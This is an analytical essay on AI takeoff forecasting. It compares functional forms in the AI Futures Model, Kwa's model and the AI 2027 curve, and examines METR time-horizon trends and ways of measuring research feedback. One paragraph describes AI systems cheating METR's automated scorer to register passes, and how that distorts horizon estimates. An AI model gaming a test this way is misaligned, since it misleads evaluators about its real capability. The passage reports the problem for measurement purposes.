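The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder takes. The modeller guesses what time horizon such a system would have and extrapolates METR's trend to that point. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the one before. With d at 1, the horizon grows exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute. With d at 0.92, the median in the model, the horizon becomes infinite after 12.5 times as many tenfold increases as the first doubling takes.

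Suppose an AI has a horizon of one hour, which doubles in four months at first, and effective compute keeps growing at a steady pace. The horizon reaches later levels after this many months:

| d | One month of work | 100 years of work | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 34 | 40 |
| 0.92 | 23 | 38 | 50 |
| 1 | 30 | 70 | never |
| 1.05 | 35 | 109 | never |

The dates in the four rows fall within about a year of each other if an Automated Coder needs a horizon of a month, but differ by more than six years if it needs a horizon of 100 years. Kokotajlo mentions both figures as possible requirements. How much the functional form matters therefore depends on the required horizon, which nobody can measure yet.

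The effect is larger still in the full model. In his note for METR, Kwa complains that this one parameter "could change the date of automated coder from 2028 to 2049". Kokotajlo found that switching to a pure exponential, with his other parameters unchanged, delayed his own date by five years to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to the four months seen recently, the date moved to 2030, which reversed most of the delay. However, Kokotajlo doubts that he should keep the other parameters fixed when he changes the form. A different form changes the meaning of "time horizon", and therefore the threshold for an Automated Coder.

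Research taste improves as effective compute raised to the power m. If coding and hardware stop improving, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last when m exceeds β. The project calls this a taste-only singularity. Its median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, which make each doubling take 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations.

The model can explode even though its ρ for compute and labour is below 0, because taste is outside the CES function. This moves the model from the bottom left cell of the six-cell table to the bottom right one, with m in place of λ. A modeller could instead treat better taste as extra labour inside the CES function, on the view that a good researcher is worth several ordinary ones. Then no draw with ρ below 0 could produce a taste-only singularity, and the 38% would shrink to the share of draws with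 ρ at 0 or above. The project's choice is more natural, because a better experiment gets more out of the same chips, but it affects takeoff more than the exact value of ρ does.

With taste outside, the outcome depends on a narrow margin between two uncertain numbers. Raising m by 27% would turn the median case into an explosion. The project estimates m from how quickly AI systems have passed through the human range on a variety of metrics, and that speed may not carry over to choosing experiments. A small change can greatly alter the timeline. If the first doubling of research speed takes a year and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, as in the forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, a thousandfold speed-up takes just over three years. If each later doubling instead takes 20% longer than the one before, the same speed-up takes 26 years. Research speeds up sooner than this in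 the actual simulations because compute grows and coding improves.

The taste function also extrapolates a long way. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, and taste rises exponentially with distance from the median. An AI three times as far above the median would therefore get about 50 times as much value per experiment as the median researcher. No human data reach that far, so the curve beyond the data, up to the limit the model sets on taste, is purely an assumption.

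Some of the apparent findings also come from the parameter ranges. In the simulations, earlier automation goes with faster takeoff, partly because the project specified in advance that fast improvement in coding and fast improvement in taste tend to occur together. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link between early automation and fast takeoff is correct, since a late takeoff would have far more compute to draw on.

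The model gives a 43% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years. Lifland raises this to 60% by hand, mainly because the model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo thinks that for now "disputes about the proper way to model takeoff matter more than evidence" about parameters, and the model's sensitivity to its switches supports this view.

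The forecasts change often. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project revised the model again and reported slightly shorter timelines.

### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa set out to find how much of this machinery the date of automation needs. His model consists of two equations:

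Ṡ = (L/(1−f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

f/(1−f) = (CS/E)^v

S is software efficiency, C is compute, L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of them, and v sets how fast the share rises after that. L is divided by 1−f because people work only on the remaining tasks.

| Choice | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
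|---|---|---|
| Substitution between tasks | very weak (ρ = −2) | none |
| Full automation | reached at a finite level | approached but never reached |
| Labour and compute | CES, mild complements | Cobb-Douglas |
| Source of the dates | METR's time horizons | software efficiency, now growing fivefold a year |
| Research taste | separate skill | left out |

Kwa describes most of these choices as deliberately conservative, but his median date for 99% automation is still 2032. He concludes that the larger model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications".

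The third check shows where the date comes from. At the middle of his ranges, AI can do 37.5% of research tasks at the start of 2026, and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, 2.6-fold from chips and fivefold from software. For the share of tasks AI can do, f, to reach 99%, f/(1−f) has to rise 165-fold, from 0.6 to 99. With 1/v at 2.85, this requires a two-million-fold rise in effective compute. At a constant growth rate, that takes 5.7 years, until the autumn of 2031.

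This calculation leaves out the law of motion but comes within about a year of Kwa's median, because over this period the feedback from automation is roughly cancelled by ideas becoming harder to find and compute growing more slowly. His forecast is therefore close to a simple extrapolation of today's growth along a logistic curve. Moving 1/v across his range, from 1.5 to 4.2, shifts the date from 2029 to 2034, and he confirms in his sensitivity analysis that v and β matter most.

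In Kwa's model, 1/(1−f) is close to (CS/E)^v once AI does most of the tasks. With chips and staff fixed, the growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(αv−β), so it rises only if αv exceeds β. In Kwa's ranges, α is at most 0.35, v at most 0.67 and β at least 0.3. The product αv is therefore at most about 0.23, so no draw from these ranges can produce explosive growth while chips and staff stay fixed.

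Kwa writes that without research taste, a strictly logistic curve makes super-exponential growth impossible unless the inputs themselves grow super-exponentially. This is true within his parameter ranges, but his two equations would produce a software intelligence explosion with α at 0.5, v at 0.8 and β at 0.3. His choice of ranges rules one out, and a reader may not think to look there for the assumption.

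Growth in compute also accounts for most of the gain in research output. By 2035, at middle values, it multiplies output about 110-fold, while growth in labour, including automation to 99.9%, multiplies it about 7-fold. The combined gain is within the 300-fold to 3,000-fold range that Kwa reports. Most of it would disappear if the supply of chips stopped growing today.

So the two models agree on the date of automation, but that is little evidence about what follows. They aren't independent evidence for the date either, since both use Jones's law, a logistic automation curve and similar projections of compute. Kwa suspects that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. But he reports that the AI Futures Model gives 2049 at some values of d. He distrusts those values because he considers time horizons too poorly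 defined to determine d. That is a good reason to prefer another anchor, but a weaker reason to be confident about 2036.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 curve

Before the AI Futures Model, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the timelines model for *AI 2027*. It forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does the work of a company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. In the simpler of its two versions, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time started at 15 minutes in early 2025 and took 4.5 months to double for the first time. They gave a 45% probability to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

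A computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), worked out the equation behind that description:

H(t) = H₀ (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2/ln(1−α))

H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time and α the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time. The expression reaches infinity at t = T₀/α, or 45 months after the start. It solves the toy equation Ȧ = kA^p with p at about 1.15, so the 10% rule is a power law.

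Neither the starting horizon nor the horizon required of a superhuman coder appears in T₀/α. A Reddit user tried the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and it still gave a median of 2035. The two forecasters' requirements differ 80-fold, at 1.5 months for Jurkovic and 10 years for Lifland, but the equation reaches them only about eight months apart, after roughly 29 and 37 months. On an exponential with the same first doubling time, they would be 28 months apart.

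In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the AI Futures Project replied that how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI already is. On this view, anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to the right.

That is the correct way to read the law. In the nanosecond case, it gives a first doubling time of about 16 years and an infinite horizon after about 163 years, so the absurdity goes away. But titotal's observation still shows that the doubling time and α determine when the horizon becomes infinite. The modellers estimated the doubling time from recent data and chose α by judgement. Halving α to 5% would have moved the date of infinity from 45 months to 90. The original model included no uncertainty in α, which Lifland corrected in a later version.

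Running the curve backwards is a crude way to test it. METR's figure for GPT-3, from mid-2020, is a horizon of about two seconds. Without any speed-up from AI research, the *AI 2027* curve reaches two seconds 5.7 years before it reaches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes, while an exponential with a constant 4.5-month doubling time reaches it 3.3 years before. The actual gap was about 4.7 years, so the test favours neither. The modellers also give little weight to models that old, and think GPT-3's true horizon was essentially zero.

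#### The curve between two endpoints

The model then added a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research, which was 1.1 at the start and 8.5 for a superhuman coder in Lifland's median estimate, and was interpolated in between. titotal ran this part of the model backwards and found it implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own guess was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

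Lifland traced this to a bug. The code interpolated geometrically between 1.1 and 8.5, but he had meant to interpolate geometrically between the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1. Both rules have the same endpoints, but halfway along, the published rule gives a multiplier of 3.06 and the intended one gives 1.87. Changing only this rule moved the median date by nine months.

This is the matched-curves example again, in a widely read forecast. Fitting could not have revealed the mistake, because no data existed for the middle of the curve. Running the equations backwards revealed it, because the published rule implies past multipliers below 1, which would mean that early AI tools made researchers slower than having none. After the fix, the super-exponential curve matched the old data points much better, and the exponential curve matched the earliest points worse. The *Response* attributes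 the good match largely to luck, because nobody had tested it before publication.

The best-known chart from *AI 2027* showed an illustrative curve that the model had not generated. According to the caption, each doubling of the horizon would be 15% easier than the last, but the code applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. Readers compared new AI systems with this curve for months without noticing the mistake, because the intended and plotted curves both look plausible against so few data points.

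#### Does the horizon have to become infinite?

The main argument for the super-exponential form doesn't rest on data. Because METR measures tasks by human working time, an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI arrives at a finite level of effective compute, the horizon must at some point start growing faster than exponentially.

titotal thinks an infinite horizon makes no sense, since it would describe a task that a person could finish only in infinite time. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog similarly objected that even a superintelligence is a finite system. Lifland replied with a thought experiment about human coders sped up 100 times. If they have at least a 2% chance per attempt of solving a task of any length, and can tell when they have succeeded, 100 attempts give them an 87% chance. That exceeds the 80% success threshold,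 so a finite speed-up is enough for an infinite horizon.

If the 2% holds for tasks that take centuries, which nobody can check, the thought experiment shows that the charge of absurdity is mistaken. It doesn't determine the shape of the curve. Lifland accepts that the horizon could conceivably grow exponentially up to a year and shoot up only after that. His second argument is that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, which transfer between tasks better than specialised knowledge does. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings from his own coding experience, he expected the trend to bend noticeably only at horizons of weeks to months. By that estimate, his function accelerates too much at short horizons relative to long ones. He tried other functions, found none that was better and equally simple, and kept the same one with d at 0.92.

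His reason for keeping it was simplicity, and titotal showed how much that can matter. Two curves with three parameters each fit METR's data about equally well. One is the *AI 2027* equation with refitted numbers, which reaches infinity before 2030. In the other, which titotal calls "quadexp", the exponent is a quadratic function of time, and the horizon in 2030 is a few months. A wider set of six curves, none of which titotal endorses, reaches the two forecasters' requirements on these dates:

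| Curve | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 10 hours | never | never |

The *Response* agrees with this part of the critique and says it would have suited the project's own blog. The mid-2026 dates have passed without a superhuman coder, and even the Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone, was still a forecast in the project's August update.

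#### Five years of difference

Corrections prompted by the critics titotal and Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller ones of the project's own, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder in the old model from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The AI Futures Model then moved the date later still. With median parameters and the super-exponential curve in both, the old model gives January 2027 and the new one December 2031.

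The AI Futures Project attributes one year of this gap of about five years to updated parameter values, another to slower projected growth in compute and staff, and a third to adding experiment compute, which the old model lacked. The remaining two years come from a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation, partly because of the interpolation rule and partly because of an assumption that the builders had not realised they were making. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, the growth rate of software efficiency doubled permanently. That amounts to setting β to 0, the row of the six-cell table in which an explosion needs no evidence about r. About three of the five years therefore came from changes to the equations and two from changes to the numbers.

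## Whether trends in AI capability can tell one growth curve from another

Changes to the equations moved the AI Futures Project's forecast by about three years, so it matters which curve AI progress follows. METR's time horizon is the natural measure to check, because it covers AI systems released since 2019 and several takeoff models use it as an input.

METR estimates an AI's time horizon by fitting a curve of its success rate against task length on a suite of software tasks, then finding the length at which it succeeds half the time. On a plot of log horizon against release date, exponential growth is a straight line, super-exponential growth bends upwards, and saturating growth flattens out.

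### Doubling times by start date

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) fits straight lines from different start dates:

| AIs released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold |

If growth had been exponential all along, the doubling times in the table would differ only by chance. Instead, they get shorter as the start date moves later. Steady super-exponential growth would cause this, but so would a single speed-up around 2024.

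The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's previous suite, the doubling time from 2023 onwards was 165 days, with a confidence interval of 129 to 211. That overlaps with the interval for the whole period, 162 to 223, so the old suite gave only weak evidence of any speed-up. On the new suite, the estimate from 2023 onwards fell to 131 days.

Fitting the trend over a shorter period gives faster growth but uses data from fewer AIs. The post *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of four months for 2024 and 2025 together and three months for 2025 alone. Its author nevertheless expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

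### Four curves through the same points

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, compares curves using item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. Here the AIs are the students and the tasks are the questions. Difficulty rises with the time a task takes people, but tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

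The reanalysis then lets ability follow one of four curves over time. All four fit the data up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about equally well. They give these dates for a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, the second being a possible requirement for the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder:

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | Sep 2028 | Jul 2032 |
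| Power law | Jan 2028 | Jun 2030 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Dec 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The 95% interval for the 125-year date runs from June 2031 to October 2033 with a straight-line fit, and from July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic fit. A forecaster who reported only the straight-line interval would leave out most of the quadratic one. Both intervals are too narrow, because the reanalysis treats the human times as exactly known.

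A fifth curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for each unknown, called a prior, and updates it using the data. Here the data barely changed the prior for the date of infinity, so they gave almost no information about a singularity.

The tie among the four curves is weaker evidence than it looks. The scores measure how well each version of the model predicts hidden results on individual tasks. The model gives every AI its own ability, which can lie above or below the curve, and it can estimate that ability from the AI's other results. Predicting one hidden result therefore hardly tests the curve, and the scores would probably have been close whichever curve was right. A harder test would hide all the results of some AIs and predict later releases from earlier ones.

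In the discussion of the reanalysis, a commenter familiar with METR's methods replied that including results back to GPT-2 in 2019 would favour the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law. Refitting with the older AIs changed little, but the longer series has a visible kink in 2024 that no single smooth curve fits well.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues for a plateau. It fits an S-shaped curve to METR's original data and puts the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, in the past. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so the estimated ceiling depends heavily on the last few data points. Later measurements can rule out particular ceilings, though. One curve that titotal drew in 2025 levelled off at a time horizon of 10 hours, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now puts Claude Mythos Preview,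 an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. An S-curve with a ceiling of a few weeks would still fit.

### A break or a bend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests how well eight curves predict later data. It fits each curve to the early part of a series, predicts the results of models released in the next six months, then adds a data point and repeats. The series are METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML.

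On the first three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning line starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. Several smooth, upward-bending curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

A made-up index shows why the two are hard to separate. Suppose it rises by 8 points a year for two years and by 16 points a year after that. The quadratic in the last column is the one that fits the first four years best:

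| Year | Two straight lines | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 16 | 18 |
| 3 | 32 | 31 |
| 4 | 48 | 49 |
| 5 | 64 | 70 |
| 7 | 96 | 124 |

During the first four years, the curves never differ by more than 1.5 points. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report a one-point gap on the real index between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8. Six months past the last data point, the curves are still only about three points apart, so a six-month prediction test would do little to distinguish them. Three years past it, the gap is 28 points.

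The two descriptions also suggest different causes. The broken line implies that one invention caused the speed-up, so forecasters should expect steady growth until the next one. The smooth curve implies that whatever caused the speed-up is still getting stronger, as a feedback loop would. Epoch AI's result slightly favours the broken line, but its analysts separated ordinary models from reasoning models after seeing the speed-up.

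WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark allows an AI only five attempts and no outside tools, or because only about a year of its data predates reasoning models. The three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train AIs by trial and error. An equation fitted to these measures may not describe parts of AI research that are harder to check, such as choosing what to work on.

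### What the newest measurements can add

Exponential and super-exponential curves differ most at the longest time horizons, where METR's measurements are weakest. As Ord notes, METR says its current suite can't be used to measure horizons beyond 16 hours. A lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is consistent with either exponential or sharply super-exponential growth.

A shortage of hard tasks makes it difficult to measure differences between the most capable AIs. Suppose each doubling of task length cuts an AI's odds of success by 45%, which is roughly the case if its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. An AI with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would then pass 93% of one-hour tasks, and one with a 50% horizon of 200 hours would pass 99%. On 16-hour tasks, they would pass 55% and 90%. Long tasks therefore separate the two AIs much more clearly, but METR acknowledges that its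 suite has relatively few tasks that the latest models fail.

The human times for those tasks are often estimated rather than measured. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the 228 tasks have no valid measured time, so METR uses an expert's estimate. The share is higher among long tasks. In the discussion of the reanalysis, a statistician who works with METR said that about five of the 30 longest tasks have measured times.

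Errors of this kind can change the shape of the curve as well as shift it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in task lengths could lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 30% cut equals about two months of progress and a 60% cut nearly six. A correction that affected every AI equally would not change the curve's shape, but one that mainly affected the newest AIs could remove an apparent acceleration. A 60% cut would also put Claude Mythos Preview's lower bound at about 6 hours, which would make titotal's 10-hour ceiling possible again.

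Cheating causes a similar problem. A program scores METR's tasks, so an AI that tricks the program gets a pass unless somebody notices. Suppose an AI passes 60% of tasks of a given length, but a sixth of those passes come from tricking the scorer. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 50% and, with the same slope as above, makes the horizon 1.6 times shorter, which is equivalent to losing two to three months of progress. Near the top of the suite, a handful of disputed runs could make that much difference. If more capable AIs cheat more often, counting the cheats as passes would bend the trend upwards and counting them as failures would bend it downwards.

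### Measuring part of a curve

Better tasks would help forecast the next year or two, but they could not show whether growth is heading for a singularity. Ord's integral condition on Ȧ = f(A) depends on the whole curve, including levels of A nobody has reached. He concludes that without strong assumptions about the functional form, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity.

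Two invented laws show how misleading a long record could be:

- **Fast, then capped.** Let Ȧ = A^1.5 until A has risen a million-fold, which takes about two years, and let the growth rate stay constant after that. Every measurement during those two years fits a curve heading for infinity. A then doubles every six hours forever, but is finite on every date.
- **Slow, then explosive.** Let Ȧ = A^0.9 until A has risen a million-fold, which takes 30 years, and let the exponent then become 1.5. For three decades growth slows down. Eight years later A is infinite.

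Nobody proposes either law, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the functional form. Ord still counts a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also consider evidence about how the elasticity is changing, and about how far and how fast the time for one round of the feedback loop can fall. He warns that behaviour near the threshold is extremely sensitive to small differences, while measurements of AI are rough. This is a problem because central estimates of the returns to research in AI software lie close to 1.

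### Measuring on the wrong scale

Whether growth looks super-exponential can depend on the units. Ord gives the example of chess, where players' Elo ratings are a logarithm of a more basic measure, their odds of winning. A gain of 400 points corresponds to a tenfold increase in those odds. If a chess program gains 50 points every year, its rating rises linearly, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 33% a year.

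Measuring a quantity on a bounded scale can remove a singularity, but taking its logarithm cannot, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 10% of its working hours, and the rate falls by two percentage points a year. The average time between mistakes rises from 10 hours to 12.5, 17, 25 and 50, and becomes infinite after five years, when the error rate reaches zero. Ord considers the time horizon a measure like the average time between mistakes. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the sort of tasks in the suite, but the AI might still be poor at learning new skills or slower than a later system.

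The shape of the curve depends on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines an AI's horizon as the task length at which its success rate drops below that of the people who attempted METR's tasks. Those people also fail more often on longer tasks. This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon. In a comment on a later post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the measure's proponent argued that the human-relative horizon is probably growing hyperbolically, while METR's trend is probably exponential.

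The definition helps produce the hyperbola. The success curves for humans and the AI both fall as tasks get longer, but the AI's is steeper. As the AI's slope flattens towards the human slope, the task length at which the curves cross goes to infinity, even if the AI improves at a steady pace. The people in METR's sample also had weak incentives to finish long tasks, which makes the human curve steeper and brings forward the date when the crossing point reaches infinity.

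Nguyen and Fithian look for distortions within METR's scale by estimating how difficult tasks of each length are for AIs, without assuming that every doubling of length adds the same difficulty. They find that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predict held-out results better than METR's method does.

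They do not dispute the exponential trend in horizons, but their finding implies that the underlying ability, measured on their scale, has been accelerating. If ability had risen steadily, the horizon would have grown quickly from 2 minutes to 30 and then slowed down. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and the best AIs have since passed several hours with no such slowdown. A modeller who uses log horizon as the measure of capability in a takeoff equation would miss this acceleration.

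### Why nobody can test the feedback loop on the past

Checking a takeoff model against capability trends tests only its outcome. One could also test the mechanism by running the equations from a past date and comparing the results with what happened. In his note for METR, Kwa says he would like to do this but considers it probably infeasible. His model is mainly about the automation of AI research, and very little of that research was automated before 2025.

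With his parameters, the effect would have been small. At the middle of his ranges, the speed of software progress rises with labour per remaining human task to the power 0.21. If AI could do 10% of research tasks in 2024, it would have sped up progress by about 2%. With 37.5% of tasks at the start of 2026, the speedup would be 10%. Neither effect would be visible, because published estimates of yearly algorithmic progress across the whole process of building a model differ by much more, with one at 3.5-fold and another at 10-fold.

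Data from before 2025 can still test other parts of a model, such as how progress responded to more staff and more chips. Only later data can test the feedback itself, and Kwa's equation does poorly in the first comparison. METR's assessment of Anthropic put the past year's speed-up in benchmark scores at 1.9-fold, or 1.5-fold at the low end. Even at 1.5-fold, if AI caused the whole speed-up, Kwa's equation implies that AI was doing about 85% of research tasks. Anthropic's estimate for August was 26%.

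Extra labour may count for more than Kwa assumed, or AI may also improve the choice of experiments, an effect he leaves out. Benchmark scores may also have risen for reasons unrelated to research speed, such as more chips. One company's results over one year aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Measuring the feedback without choosing a curve

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the current strength of the feedback instead of fitting a whole curve. They ask whether the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would rise as efficiency rises, with human labour, chips and other outside inputs held fixed.

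Better algorithms make the next discovery easier or harder to find, and they also make AI systems more capable, which lets those systems do more research. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the speed of progress by a% through the first effect and by b% through the second. Acceleration sustains itself if a + b exceeds 1 or, equivalently when a is below 1, if b/(1−a) exceeds 1. This ratio is the product of three numbers: the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to algorithms.

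The test doesn't require a power law, because none of the three responses has to stay constant. The result also doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. The estimate of 6.5 for the response of capability to algorithms comes from measuring capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Squaring that measure would double the estimate to 13 but halve the response of research effort to capability, so the product would be the same.

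In their calibration, one extra point on the index has to raise research effort by 15%, and the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported works out at only 9%. Two adjustments pull the 9% in opposite directions:

- The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising. If it rose in a straight line from zero, its latest value would be twice the average, about 17%, which is above the threshold.
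- Making staff four times as productive doesn't quadruple research effort, because research also needs chips. If labour has a weight of one-third, close to the share of salaries in one estimate of training costs, effort rises only 1.6-fold. The average is then 3% per point and the latest value about 6%.

So even this method needs an assumption about the shape of a curve to say where things stand now.

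They also suggest a second route that does not rely on what staff say. Other research implies that one point on the index is worth about 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If companies spend their money efficiently, multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the response of research effort to one point on the index. For that response to exceed 15%, the share would have to exceed half at the upper figure. At the lower figure, even spending the entire budget on AI researchers would not be enough. No company publishes this share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the portion of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

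That growth also affects the returns to research, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1 because algorithms and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. If AI coding already made up 10% of research spending and grew 100-fold in half a year, research effort would be growing almost sevenfold a year, which would lower the returns to about 0.6 and raise the threshold to about 27%. But the formula holds only when growth is steady, and a 100-fold jump is not steady growth, so this calculation mainly shows how soon the calibration could go out of date.

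#### What they ask companies to publish

Most of the missing numbers are inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues list what outsiders have and what they would like:

| Quantity | Available now | Requested |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | estimates that rely on uncertain compute figures after 2024 | training compute of newer models |
| Human researchers | total headcount | staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately |
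| Experiments | rough shares of compute for a few developers | spending by research area over time |
| AI researchers | no spending data | compute spent on running them, over time |
| Total research spending | compute spending for several companies | yearly totals with a price index for the inputs |
| Effect of better AI on research | staff surveys and benchmarks | randomised trials, and results on real training problems |
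| Effect of algorithms on capability | the effect of compute, used as a substitute | efficiency gains at several sizes of training run |

In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham credit AI companies with releasing a lot of useful data in the previous six months. They think the biggest gaps in the data are the pace of algorithmic progress inside the companies, the split of research spending and the share of advances that AI produces.

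The last row of the table matters most for a takeoff. Suppose capability is C = A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. The two equations give identical results while A is smaller than T, so no capability trend from that period could distinguish them. In a software intelligence explosion, A grows and T stays fixed. Once A passes T, capability can keep growing without limit under the first equation but stays at T² under the second.

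#### Compared with structural models

A structural model needs an equation for every step from research inputs to progress. Tadepalli's simulations, for example, needed one functional form for the automation curve and another for how tasks combine. But a structural model can use years of indirect evidence, such as headcount, chip prices and the length of tasks that AIs complete, and it can forecast what happens after the inputs change.

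Cunningham and colleagues need fewer assumptions, but an elasticity measured today describes only current conditions. They point out that AI may speed up some parts of model training and not others, which would give a "growth spurt" instead of a lasting acceleration. If training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even making that process free would only double efficiency. The elasticity would be above the threshold early in the spurt but would soon fall below it.

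Their method also relies on past data about human researchers. There is hardly any record of AI doing research, so they combine people, AI systems and experiments into a single quantity of research effort. They can then use how progress has responded to human researchers to predict how it will respond to AI ones. If AI researchers duplicate each other's work less than people do, or make different kinds of discovery, that prediction will be wrong.

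Repeated measurements of the same elasticity could also test structural models. If compute and labour combine by Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, a 1% rise in labour raises research effort by 0.5% however much labour there is. At the AI Futures Project's median ρ of −0.155, the effect falls to 0.33% once labour has grown a hundredfold relative to compute. A company could distinguish the two cases by measuring the effect every year as it added AI researchers, but not from a chart of capability against time.

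## Reporting a forecast when the equations are uncertain

Until AI companies publish measurements of that kind, forecasters have to decide what to report while several functional forms still fit the data. Most pick one form, draw its parameters at random thousands of times and publish the spread of results. That spread is too narrow because every draw assumes the chosen form is right.

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, separates structural uncertainty, about the form of an equation, from parametric uncertainty, about the numbers in it. One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. The night before the launch, the forecast was 31°F, and engineers had data from 23 earlier flights, all launched at 53°F or above. Draper fitted six equations for the chance of seal damage, one of which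 assumed that temperature had no effect and was discredited by the data. The other five gave almost the same curve over the temperatures of the earlier flights, but at 31°F their average estimates of the chance of damage to each joint ranged from 54% to 97%.

An earlier analysis kept only one of these equations and put the chance between 50% and 100%, with 90% confidence. Draper's mixture of all six widened the interval to 33–100%. The launch looked too dangerous under either interval, but the wider one could have changed a closer decision. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) makes the general point that a forecaster who considers only one model claims more precision than the data warrant. Takeoff forecasts extrapolate much further than the 22 degrees in the launch forecast.

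### One law and four parameters

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate what happens after an AI company automates all its research. They start from AI that could replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold compute fixed and make AI labour proportional to the level of software, A, which grows according to Jones's semi-endogenous law with a Cobb-Douglas function for research effort.

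Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−(1−γ)λ) times as long as the one before, where γ is compute's weight. Davidson and Houlden define r_cog as (1−γ)λ/β, which is r multiplied by labour's weight. Progress accelerates if r_cog exceeds 1. At their median values (λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and γ = 0.5), r_cog is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. To keep A finite, they subtract a fixed amount from r_cog at every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limits of software.

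Three uncertain parameters drive the results:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
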